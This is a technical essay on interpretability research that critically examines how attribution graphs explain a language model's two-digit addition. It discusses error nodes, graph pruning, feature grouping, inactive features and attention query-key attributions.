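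Even an exact replacement score for 36+59 would not show how much the errors matter for the answer, partly because the score uses absolute values. Suppose a feature gets +10 from other features, +5 from one error node and −5 from another. The errors cancel out, but they make up half of the unsigned input. If the feature instead gets +10 and −9 from other features and +1 from an error node, the error is only 5% of the unsigned input, but removing it would halve the feature's pre-activation, from 2 to 1.

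A small error contribution can also determine which number the model gives. In this invented example, the columns show how much each possible answer's logit gets from features and from error nodes:

| Answer | From features | From error nodes | Total logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 12.3 | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| 95 | 12.0 | +0.9 | 12.9 |
| 96 | 10.5 | +0.2 | 10.7 |
| 85 | 9.0 | +0.1 | 9.1 |

The model answers 95 with a probability of about 70%. It gets the sum right only because of the error nodes, since the features alone would make 94 more likely than 95. Yet the graph's replacement score is an excellent 0.94 if the features' contributions are all positive and trace back to the tokens without further errors.

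Conversely, error nodes can account for a large share of the influence on an answer and hardly matter for understanding addition. Suppose that the features alone favour 95 and that the error nodes add 5.0 to the logit of every number, because they carry a general signal that the text is a calculation. About 30% of the influence on 95 would then start at error nodes. Removing them might make the model less likely to answer with a number at all, but it would not change which number ranks highest, because the differences between the numbers' logits would stay the same.

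Tracing the difference between two logits would be more useful. Edges are linear, so subtracting a node's edge into 94 from its edge into 95 gives its contribution to the difference. In the table, the features contribute −0.3 and the error nodes +1.5. Comparing 95 with 94 tests the last digit, while comparing it with 85 mostly tests the size. A standard graph may lack a node for 94, since *circuit-tracer* by default stops adding output tokens once they cover 95% of the probability. If the model's answer reaches that threshold alone, 94 will not be in the graph.

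Ameisen and colleagues say they use the scores to compare transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method does badly, not as fundamental quantities to optimize. They also checked that a feature's influence score is a reasonable guide to the effect of removing the feature. They removed only features in those experiments, so the results don't show whether the same holds for error nodes.

### What the errors contain

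Ameisen and colleagues call the part of the computation that their features don't capture "dark matter". Their most severe example is a request to write malware in which the user has scrambled the letters and capitalization of the key words. Haiku refuses, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so nobody can trace what activated the refusal features at the end of the prompt.

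The researchers don't find this surprising, because the prompt is very unlike the transcoder's training text. "calc: 36+59=" is much less strange. But the example shows that the errors can contain the information that determines the response even when the output features look sensible. The gap is obvious on the malware prompt because the graph shows hardly any features on those tokens. An equally important error would be easier to overlook on a sum, where features for the digits are also active.

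According to Ameisen and colleagues, one reason for the errors is that their transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the network's activity could predict about half of the corresponding error in sparse autoencoders. They suggested that this half contains features the autoencoder had not yet learned, and that the autoencoder itself may introduce much of the rest.

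An error node can contain a missing part of the model's method for computing the sum or a correction to a feature's strength, and the two look the same in the graph. If the transcoder has no feature for some pair of digits, or if its features don't capture part of a periodic code for 59, the error node carries a piece of the method that the graph lacks. If the transcoder instead makes a feature's contribution 10% too strong, the error node contains a −10% correction in the same direction, and would have a noticeable edge with no additional mechanism behind it.

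Earlier in 2024, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues included error nodes in circuits for tasks such as subject-verb agreement. Removing the errors for the residual stream did far more damage than removing those for MLP and attention outputs. This is mildly encouraging for the addition graph, whose error nodes belong to MLP outputs. But the result may not carry over from grammar to arithmetic, or from their autoencoders, which copy a network's activity, to transcoders, which have to reproduce a computation.

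In their interventions on Haiku's computation of 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features they wanted to suppress, explaining that setting features to zero is often not enough to change a model's output. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only incompletely. Some of the signal for "ends in 6" may therefore be in the error nodes, where it would survive when the features are off. It could also be in related features outside the supernode, so this is weak evidence about the error nodes.

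Arithmetic offers a better way to study error nodes, because researchers could make operand plots for them as well as for features. For each of the 10,000 sums, they could calculate the error node's edge into a target, such as the feature "_6 + _9", and plot it on the grid. A flat plot would mean that the error adds a constant. Horizontal or vertical stripes would mean that it carries information about one of the numbers, and diagonal stripes that it carries information about the sum. The error would still have no label, but researchers would know how its effect on the target varies across two-digit addition problems.

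For the difference between 95 and 94, the plot should instead compare each sum's right answer with the number just below it. If the error nodes help the right answer on nearly all sums, they do part of the adding. If they help as often as they hurt, the features do the adding and the error nodes are mostly noise.

### Do error nodes predict wrong arithmetic?

If the error nodes carried much of the computation, one might expect their influence to differ when a model makes a mistake. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct work out expressions such as (7*((5+9)+7)) step by step, in a chain of thought. They replaced the MLPs with per-layer transcoders that allow 128 active features per layer, computed an attribution graph for each step, and trained a classifier to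 recognize wrong steps from statistics of the graph.

On arithmetic, the classifier scored a randomly chosen wrong step higher than a randomly chosen correct one about 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the best other method tested. But only 1.2% of the 155,434 steps were wrong, so it is still far from a practical detector. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones too. In 10,000 steps, that means flagging about 114 real mistakes and raising more than 3,600 false alarms.

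The classifier's inputs include the total and mean influence of the error nodes. Zhao and colleagues did not test these two numbers alone. When they removed the group of statistics containing both, the classifier's score fell from 92.5% to 88.3%, the largest drop for any group. The group also contains the mean influence of all nodes, the strength of the active features and their distribution over the layers, any of which could account for the drop.

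The graphs also miss the moment when the model produces the sum. Zhao and colleagues computed each graph at the last token of a step. For the step "15 + 7 = 22", the model has already written 22 by then, so the graph explains what comes next, not how the model got 22. When they used the last token of the previous step instead, the figure fell to 86.0%, but the model has not yet begun the new step at that token.

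The two mistakes they discuss in detail are not wrong sums either, but mistakes about which operation to carry out. In one, Llama multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. Its product, 98, is correct, but it did the steps in the wrong order. Switching off a single multiplication feature fixed this. In the other, Llama misread a minus sign. The numbers in these expressions are single digits, so the additions themselves are mostly easy.

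The study therefore shows that graphs contain information about mistakes in arithmetic problems, but not that error nodes predict wrong additions. A more direct test would use a model that gets some two-digit sums wrong, such as 18L, which fails on 1.4% of them, and compute the graphs at "=". If the error nodes have more influence on wrong sums than on correct sums of similar size, that greater influence is a warning sign of a mistake. It still would not show that error nodes cause the mistakes, because unusual inputs could both confuse the model and make the transcoder less accurate.

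### Removing and swapping the errors on sums

A causal test has to change the errors, and the simplest one runs the local replacement model on all 10,000 sums with every error vector set to zero and the attention patterns still fixed. If the accuracy stays near the original model's, the features are sufficient for this stage of addition. The attention patterns are kept fixed because errors also affect where the heads attend, so a failure could otherwise come from heads no longer attending to the operands.

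If accuracy collapses, the result is harder to interpret. Removing every error changes the residual stream at every layer, and the model may fail because its later layers receive unfamiliar input. Replacing each error with its average over all 10,000 sums would disrupt the model less. The average keeps whatever is common to all sums, such as a signal that the text is a calculation, and removes only what depends on the numbers. If accuracy collapsed when the errors were zeroed but not when they were averaged, the model would need the errors but would not use them to choose between 95 and 94.

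To find out what the number-dependent part contains, researchers could swap errors between sums. They would run the model on 36+59, insert the error vectors from another sum, and let the later features respond. The choice of the other sum determines what the test reveals:

| Errors from | What differs from 36+59 | Expected answer if the errors carry this information |
|---|---|---|
| 36+58 | One last digit | Shifts towards 94 |
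| 26+49 | The size, but not the last digits | Shifts towards 75 |
| 37+58 | Both numbers, but not their sum | Stays at 95 if the errors carry the sum, may change if they carry the last digits |

In the first row, only the errors at the second number and at "=" can differ, because the model processes everything before the second number in the same way. This limits where the missing information can be.

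The swaps can also measure the errors' share of the decision, which the replacement score cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit of 95 is 8 higher than that of 94 on 36+59, and 8 lower on 36+58. Inserting the errors from 36+58 into the run on 36+59 might reduce the difference from +8 to +6. The errors would then account for 2 of the 16 units between the two sums, or 12.5%. Swapping the features and keeping the errors would give the features' share. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because thresholds make features and errors depend on each other.

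Each error vector corrects the reconstruction on its own prompt, so a swap can also damage the answer because the new vector doesn't match the reconstruction it is added to. If the swap with 37+58 damages the answer without moving it towards any particular number, this mismatch is probably the cause.

Researchers should then repeat the most informative swaps in the original model by adding the difference between the two errors, $\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e}$, to the true MLP output at a chosen layer and letting all later layers run normally. If an effect also appears there, later transcoder features can't have produced it.

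Lin lists two open models with cross-layer transcoders. Llama 3.2 1B is the better starting point if it can do the sums reliably, because Gemma splits 36 into two tokens. Anthropic would have to do the work on Haiku itself, because it has both the model and the transcoder.

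## What pruning, grouping and inactive features leave out of the drawn circuit

Error nodes stand for what the transcoder's features miss. The published picture of 36+59, with its boxes for "_6 + _9" and "sum ~92", also leaves out most of the features that the transcoder did find. An algorithm made the first selection and researchers made the second by hand, so there are three objects that people may mean by "the graph":

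| Object | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | Every active feature, with the tokens, error nodes and candidate answers | Up to millions of edges, even for a short prompt |
| Pruned graph | The nodes and edges that the algorithm ranks as most influential | Often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges |
| Diagram | Groups of features that the researchers chose to show | A dozen or so boxes for 36+59 |

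### How the algorithm prunes a graph

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges. They rank nodes by their influence on the output, which they compute with the same matrix $B$ as the replacement score. A node's influence is the probability that the random walk backwards from the answer passes through it. The algorithm keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence of all nodes.

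It then rescales the remaining edges so that those into each node again add up to 1, and gives every edge a score:

$$S_{ts} = A_{ts}\,\omega_t$$

Here $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$, and $\omega_t$ is node $t$'s influence on the output (or, for an output node, the token's probability). An edge scores highly if it supplies much of the input to a node with a high $\omega_t$. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. With these settings, a pruned graph typically has a tenth of the original nodes and a five-hundredth of the original edges.

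The influence total counts a path through three features three times, so a graph that keeps 80% of the influence does not necessarily explain 80% of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues call the pruning thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve the important paths in a graph small enough to read.

They published the effect of different node thresholds for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG":

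| Node threshold | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

The completeness score measures the share of important nodes' input that comes from features or tokens. Here it counts pruned nodes as errors, so the missing 0.30 at the default threshold reflects both transcoder error and the removal of nodes by pruning.

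The paper's table is for an acronym prompt, and it has no such table for a sum. Pruning at the same threshold could remove more of the computation for a sum if many weak features contribute to it. Suppose forty features each have half a percent of the total influence and together estimate the size of the sum. The algorithm ranks features individually, so it could remove all forty, and the graph would no longer show how the model estimates size.

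Cross-layer transcoders do seem to spread work in this way. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which compares methods for selecting their features, reports that removing a single feature usually has no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when removed individually. Three faster selection methods, which estimate importance from gradients, gave nearly the same results when they could keep 400 or more features. The choice of method mattered more with fewer features, and a circuit diagram has to use far fewer than 400.

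There is also a good argument for pruning. In an August 2025 review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared pruning with training a sparser transcoder from the start. For GPT-2 graphs of a given final size, they got the best replacement scores by starting with transcoders that had roughly five to ten times as many active features as they wanted to end up with and pruning the excess.

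Some researchers select nodes before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces inputs for only the 7,500 most influential features, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the top 4,096 before applying thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. In the companion paper on Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues tagged some key nodes by hand to protect them from an extra round of pruning, so the pruned graphs they display depend partly on their judgement.

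### What a box in the diagram stands for

Each box is a supernode, a group of features that seem to play the same role on the prompt. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features promote the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues put them in one box. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

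Researchers group features because transcoders often split one concept among many of them. In one set of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, so a box labelled "say 'during'" would contain different features on different prompts. The same may be true of a box such as "sum ~92", which would make it harder to tell whether two sums use the same mechanism.

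The arrow from one box to another is a weighted average over the features in the receiving box:

$$E_{T,S} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the sending and receiving groups, and $f_t$ is the fraction of feature $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Features that get most of their input from their own group count for less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "sum = _5" box contains two features. The first gets all its input from outside the box, including 0.6 from the lookup-table box. The second gets 0.7 from the first, 0.1 from the lookup table and 0.2 from elsewhere outside the box. The arrow from the lookup table then has a weight of (1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) / 1.3, or about 0.48. The diagram doesn't show that the second feature gets most of its input from the first, or that the two may be active on different sums.

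The number of features in a group can also affect how important the group looks in an experiment. In the acronym circuit, "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. Reversing the sign of "say _A" barely changed the output, and an effect appeared only at five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the group's small size and partly to its indirect route to the answer.

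### The features that the researchers call boring

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the features in their diagrams are sufficient to produce the output, because the diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those for "this is a math problem". According to Lindsey and colleagues, many features in the addition graphs represent only that the prompt is about math or numbers, and many others make the model more likely to output a number. They call these features essential but say that they don't explain which number the model outputs.

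This is a fair reason for leaving out a feature that raises the logits of all numbers equally, but not for leaving out one that detects addition, because the plus sign helps determine which number comes out. The numbers 36 and 59 could give 23 by subtraction or 2,124 by multiplication. Suppose the "_6 + _9" feature gets 1.1 from each of the two digits and 0.5 from a feature for addition, and has a threshold of 2.4. On "36+59=" it gets 2.7 and is active. On "96−59=" it gets only 2.2 from the same digits and stays off. The addition feature would then be part of the method, even though it is active on every sum.

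Studies of neurons suggest that models must activate different sets of neurons for different operations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compared the 100 most important neurons per layer for addition and subtraction and found an average overlap of only 19% for the ones digit, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that symbolic sums, code and word problems share a core of arithmetic neurons, and that the overlap is greatest when only the top 50 to 100 per layer are counted. Something in each format must therefore activate the shared neurons. It could be a general feature for addition, or the plus sign might act on each neuron directly.

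Lindsey and colleagues found features for the type of expression in "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==". These features are also hard to treat as background, because they help determine which arithmetic circuits Haiku uses. But this prompt mixes two operations, and such features may matter less in a plain sum.

Mean ablation, which replaces a component's activity with its average over a set of prompts, can measure sufficiency without letting the boring features dominate the result. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct arithmetic when the other neurons in the middle and late MLPs were mean-ablated. Researchers could test the diagram in the same way by running 36+59 with the drawn features at their true values and every other feature at its average over the 10,000 sums. If the model still answered 95, the drawn features would be enough to pick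 out the answer, given a background common to all sums.

The choice of prompts for the average would then determine what counts as background. An average over sums alone keeps the signal for addition at roughly its normal strength. If half the prompts were subtractions, the average would weaken that signal, and the diagram might need a box for it. Ameisen and colleagues similarly suggest that future work could leave out features present on all prompts in a family.

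*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports scores for a public, hand-made subgraph of another prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". The subgraph has 21 features in five supernodes. Its completeness score is 0.70, but its replacement score is only 0.30, so less than a third of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt through the drawn features. The paper's automatic method grouped 458 features into eight supernodes and scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

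The hand-made groups were useful despite their low replacement score. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Gemma switched its answer to Austin for 38 states with the hand-made groups of Dallas features, for 40 with the automatic groups, and for at most 6 with features chosen by influence alone. Human labels evidently add something that the pruning ranking lacks. But Birardi and Paulo amplified the features twentyfold by default and counted a state as a success if any of several combinations worked. The experiment shows that the drawn features can control the answer when amplified, but it does not show that they produce it on their own at normal strength.

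### Wrong labels

Ameisen and colleagues report making many mistakes in labelling the addition features when they had only text examples to go by. They took a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature because a number ending in 5 usually follows in the examples for both. Examples in which the "_6 + _9" feature is active cannot show that it is inactive on 27+48, whose sum also ends in 5.

The operand plots show the difference, with isolated points for "_6 + _9" and diagonal stripes for "sum = _5". The wrong label would have removed the lookup step from the circuit and left a feature that appears to detect sums directly from the digits, which the parallelogram constraint rules out.

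The researchers also had trouble distinguishing low-precision features of different scales. They could not always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or merely seemed to because those numbers were common in their text samples. Plotting all 10,000 sums removes this second problem, since every pair of numbers occurs exactly once. But the plots cover only the "=" token in one format, so they cannot show whether the "_6 + _9" feature is also active in a subtraction.

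Few other subjects allow such a check. Ameisen and colleagues worry about how much worse their labels must be for features with dozens of subtly different meanings, such as those for refusing a request. So the labels in the addition diagram are probably among the most reliable in the two papers.

### Features that stay silent

Even the full graph has nodes only for active features. It therefore omits features that were inactive because other features inhibited them, including those that would have changed the model's answer had they been active.

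The clearest example in Haiku of inactive features missing from a graph comes from questions about people. Asked which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays, Haiku says it cannot find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks something. When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". A standard graph for that answer would not show the "can't answer" features because they are inactive, but the researchers found them by comparing the two prompts. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, though such effects required quite strong interventions.

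Haiku might rule out wrong sums in a similar way. In an invented example, a "sum = _4" feature has a threshold of 2.0. Features for the size and last digits of 36 and 59 add 2.5 to its input, and "_6 + _9" subtracts 1.0. The total is 1.5, so the feature is inactive. Without the inhibition, it would be active and push the model towards 94. The graph would show "_6 + _9" supporting 95 but would not show it suppressing "sum = _4".

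Pruning could make this worse. The algorithm measures influence only along paths in the graph, so it doesn't count an active feature's suppression of an inactive one. A feature that did nothing else would have zero influence and be among the first nodes pruned.

This is only a possibility, because a "sum = _4" feature might just as well be inactive because nothing activates it, and a lookup table with suitable thresholds needs no inhibition. None of the studies of addition discussed here identifies an inactive feature that rules out a wrong sum. The August 2025 review by Lindsey and colleagues lists finding important suppressive edges as an open question. It also describes a GPT-2 feature that helps complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by suppressing numbers below 11, but that feature is active, so it can appear in a graph.

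The weights between features are a weaker clue. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of 18L's addition features for interference and found that large negative weights were common between features that were never active together. Some of these weights may be interference and never affect anything, but in other cases the first feature may reliably keep the second inactive.

Comparing sums could help separate these explanations. Researchers could list the features that are active on 36+58 but not on 36+59, and add them, with their incoming edges, to the graph for 36+59. Ameisen and colleagues say that inactive features can be included if one already has a hypothesis about which ones matter. If "sum = _4" would cross its threshold without its negative edges, then inhibition is keeping it inactive. Removing the source of those edges in Haiku should then activate the feature and move the answer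 towards 94.

### A diagram as a hypothesis

Lindsey and colleagues have a reasonable reply to most of these complaints. They describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" and treat the graphs as hypotheses, which they test by intervening in the original model. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not change either to fit the results. A hypothesis does not have to mention every feature, and a diagram with hundreds of boxes would be much harder to test.

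Suppressing features is a good way to test whether a particular mechanism exists. If suppressing the "_6 + _9" features disrupts the last digit of the answer but not its overall size, those features help determine the last digit, even if the diagram omits other parts of the computation. But the test is somewhat lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

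Testing the drawn boxes gives much weaker evidence that nothing important is missing. For example, suppressing the last-digit features made a hidden carry less plausible, but *Modular Arithmetic* suggests that models probably handle carries separately from the circuits for individual digits. If Haiku worked out a carry from its features for the exact numbers 36 and 59, those experiments might not have disrupted that carry.

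## How far query-key attributions explain the routing of numbers

The attention heads that bring 36 and 59 to the "=" token have no nodes even in the full graph, because the method treats their attention patterns as constants. In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues published a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features. They tried it on Haiku, and one of their prompts contains a sum.

### An attention score as a list of feature pairs

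Before the softmax, a head's attention score is bilinear. It is linear in the vector $\mathbf{x}_q$ at the receiving position (the query side) and also linear in the vector $\mathbf{x}_k$ at the attended position (the key side). Apart from a constant factor,

$$s = \mathbf{x}_q^T\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$$

Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features, a bias and a reconstruction error:

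$$\mathbf{x}_q = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}_q, \qquad \mathbf{x}_k = \sum_j a'_j \mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}_k$$

Multiplying the two sums gives one term for every pair of parts. The term for query-side feature $i$ and key-side feature $j$ is $a_i\,a'_j\,\mathbf{v}_i^T W_{QK}\mathbf{v}_j$. Other terms pair a feature with a bias, the two biases with each other, or an error with any part on the other side. All the terms add up exactly to the score. A QK attribution is the list of these terms, sorted by size.

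Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at "=" gives the token 59 a score of 6.0. One feature is active at "=" and marks a sum that still needs its answer. Two are active at 59:

| At "=" (query side) | "Number after a plus sign" | "Ends in 9" | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sum needs an answer" | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bias | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

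The first entry, 2.4, could be the product of activations of 3 and 4 and a value of 0.2 for $\mathbf{v}_i^T W_{QK}\mathbf{v}_j$. It is the largest term, so the main explanation would be that the head connects unfinished sums with numbers that follow a plus sign.

The column for "ends in 9" adds up to only 0.2. If the real scores were like this, suppressing "ends in 9" would lower the score from 6.0 to 5.8, and the last-digit and size paths would stay separate even if attention were free to change. The paths would not stay separate if the column added up to 3 or 4.

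Terms that involve an error supply 2.3 of the 6.0, or 38%. Errors account for a larger share here than in an ordinary edge because the score is a product of two vectors, each imperfectly reconstructed. If features and biases supplied 80% of the relevant part of each vector, they would account for only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the score.

### Finding the heads that matter

A head can attend strongly to 59 and still copy nothing that affects the sum. To find the heads whose patterns need explaining, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, which divide the attention-mediated part of a graph edge among the heads. For a source feature at position $p_s$ and a target feature at $p_t$ in the next layer, this part is

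$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(\mathbf{v}_t^T\, O_h V_h\, \mathbf{v}_s\right)\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations, $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV circuit and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight. Each term of the sum is one head's loading. The bracketed expression measures how strongly the head maps the source feature onto the target's direction. A head with an attention weight of 0.6 and a bracketed value of 0.05 contributes less than one with a weight of 0.2 and a bracketed value of 0.5.

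This only works if the edge crosses a single attention layer. Features in a transcoder graph can be many layers apart, and at each layer in between, information can pass through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream. Across $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, that makes $(H+1)^L$ routes. With 32 heads per layer, there are 33 routes across one layer and about 1.2 million across four, before counting the tokens the information could stop at on the way. Adding up all the routes is easy because everything is linear once attention is frozen, but dividing the total among them is hard. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

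The solution is to place features so densely that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. Kamath and colleagues call this checkpointing, and they experimented with three versions:

- Multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, had described in an informal update, replace an attention layer with features that a fixed mixture of heads carries from token to token.
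- Autoencoders on the output of every attention layer add nodes to a graph that otherwise consists of transcoder features.
- Autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer take the place of the transcoders, and edges run only between adjacent layers.

They chose the autoencoders on the residual stream because, with the other two versions, errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

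This choice makes attributions through the MLPs less exact. In a transcoder graph, the nonlinear step happens inside the features, so the edges between them are exact for the prompt. But two residual-stream features may have a whole MLP between them, and the gradient through it gives only the effect of a very small change. Kamath and colleagues accept that such attributions may be uninterpretable or "highly 'local'" to one prompt.

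That tradeoff suits addition poorly, because the MLPs do most of the computation. If some neurons respond to a 6 and a 9 together, the gradient on 36+59 describes the effect of slightly weakening the signal for 9, but gives little information about the effect of changing the 9 to an 8. So a graph that explains why "=" attends to 59 might describe the lookup step less well than the March 2025 graph did.

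### How Haiku checks "18+5=23?"

The arithmetic case in Kamath and colleagues' paper builds on an example about the color of bananas. When asked to answer yes or no, Haiku says "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when the stated color is red. The researchers expected Haiku to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of this.

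Two sets of attention heads compare the stated color with "banana" directly. One set, called concordance heads, attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and its output feeds features for plausible properties of things. The other set, called discordance heads, attends when the two do not fit, and its output feeds features for discordant statements. These features lead to the "Yes" or "No" answer.

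The same heads do this for "18+5=23?", where Haiku answers "Yes", and for the version with a 6 in place of the 5, where it answers "No". Here they attend from the token 23 back to the second operand. The signs in the table show whether the pair of features raises or lowers the attention score:

| Prompt | Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
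| Banana, yellow | Yellow | Banana | + | − |
| Banana, red | Red | Banana | − | + |
| 18+5=23? | Numbers 5 apart | 5 | + | − |
| 18+6=23? | Numbers 5 apart | 6 | − | + |

Haiku seems to use its ability to recognize sequences that go up in fives. Since 23 is 5 more than 18, the second operand should be 5, and the heads respond to whether it is 5. The researchers again saw no clear sign that Haiku first computes 23 or 24 and then compares it with the stated answer.

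For the sums, this account rests on observed attention patterns and QK attributions. The interventions Kamath and colleagues report for these heads used the banana prompts. They strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature on the query side of the two sets of heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more, and even moderate changes switched Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because several things have to fit before Haiku accepts a statement.

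The heads are the same in both cases, so they plausibly also cause the answers about sums. The weights provide further support. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads, which fits a general role in detecting matches and mismatches and doesn't depend on any autoencoder. But the sums would be easy to test directly. On "18+5=23?", one could weaken the query-side feature for numbers 5 apart, substitute one for numbers 6 apart, and see whether Haiku answers "No".

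Kamath and colleagues also leave the routing of the first operand unexplained, even in this prompt. A feature at the token 23 can mark a distance of 5 from 18 only if an earlier head has already brought information about 18 to that token, and they don't explain that earlier step.

### Checking a sum and computing one

The prompt "18+5=23?" already includes an answer, and whether a head attends to the 5 is the result of a comparison. At the "=" in "36+59=", the heads have no stated answer to compare, so they have to bring both numbers to that token whatever their values. Kamath and colleagues conclude that models have distinct mechanisms for validating and computing answers, and they cite work on open models that suggests the same.

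The check may not apply to most stated sums. Sequences that go up in fives are common in text, but to check "36+59=95?" this way, Haiku would need a feature for numbers that are 59 apart. Haiku might use other properties instead. Kamath and colleagues point out that a person can reject 24×4=1023331 from its size alone, and they suggest that different concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement.

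The case suggests that an attention score can depend on a relation between numbers, and that part of the arithmetic therefore takes place in the QK circuit. If something similar happened at "=" in 36+59, the published graph would omit part of the addition, because its attention patterns are frozen. The averaging experiment on Llama-3-8B makes this less likely for ordinary sums, because the first heads to collect operands in that model still worked when their queries contained no information about the operands.

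Kamath and colleagues have no case study of how Haiku gathers the operands while it computes a sum. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published one for any model. The closest recent study is *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which tracks what information attention brings to the final token but doesn't explain why attention moves that information. After each attention and MLP module, the study reads off the token that the vector at the final position would predict. The first operand was the top prediction after at least one layer's attention module in 49% of cases, and the second operand was in 45%. This happened around layer 21 on average. Neither operand was the top prediction after any MLP.

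In 64% of cases only one of the two operands appeared, which the study takes as a hint that the model may need to attend explicitly to just one. If all three percentages refer to the same set of sums, both operands appeared in about 15% of cases and neither in about 21%, so the reading method probably misses a good deal. It can detect the number 59 only in a form that would make the model write "59", so it could miss a signal such as "ends in 9" or "near 60". The head-removal results for Llama-3-8B are also evidence against the idea that attending to one operand is enough, at least for sums of three numbers, since removing the head for the second number nearly always led to a wrong answer.

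### Competition and position

A QK attribution explains the score for one token, but the softmax computes attention weights by comparing scores across tokens. Suppose the head in the first table gives 59 a score of 6.0 and 36 a score of 4.0. It then attends about 7.4 times as strongly to 59, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Features and biases contribute 3.7 to the score for 59, and error terms contribute 2.3. These attributions alone don't explain the preference for 59, because it also depends on the score for 36. The preference comes entirely from features and biases if they contribute 1.7 to the score for 36 and errors contribute 2.3, but entirely from errors if those contributions are 3.7 and 0.3.

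For two tokens, subtracting one list of attributions from the other would show why a head attends to one token more than the other. With many tokens, it is less clear which comparisons are important. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter. The problem remained in May 2026, when *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool for inspecting individual heads. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues had studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not have seen such a rule.

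*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ACC++, which accounts for the softmax directly. The method starts with a head and a pair of tokens it attends between. It splits the vector at one of the tokens into the outputs of all earlier components, then splits each output along the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$, the directions through which the head reads its input. It removes these pieces one by one, starting with the one that seems to affect the attention weight most, and recomputes the softmax each time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention, in the sense that the head would not have attended there without them.

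The method needs no replacement model, so it introduces no transcoder error. But the signals still need labels. Automatically generated descriptions fitted a signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, but for only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues also do not trace what made an MLP produce a signal. On 36+59, they might find that an MLP at the token 59 draws the head's attention, but not what in the prompt that MLP was responding to. Their test tasks include one about which number is greater, but not addition.

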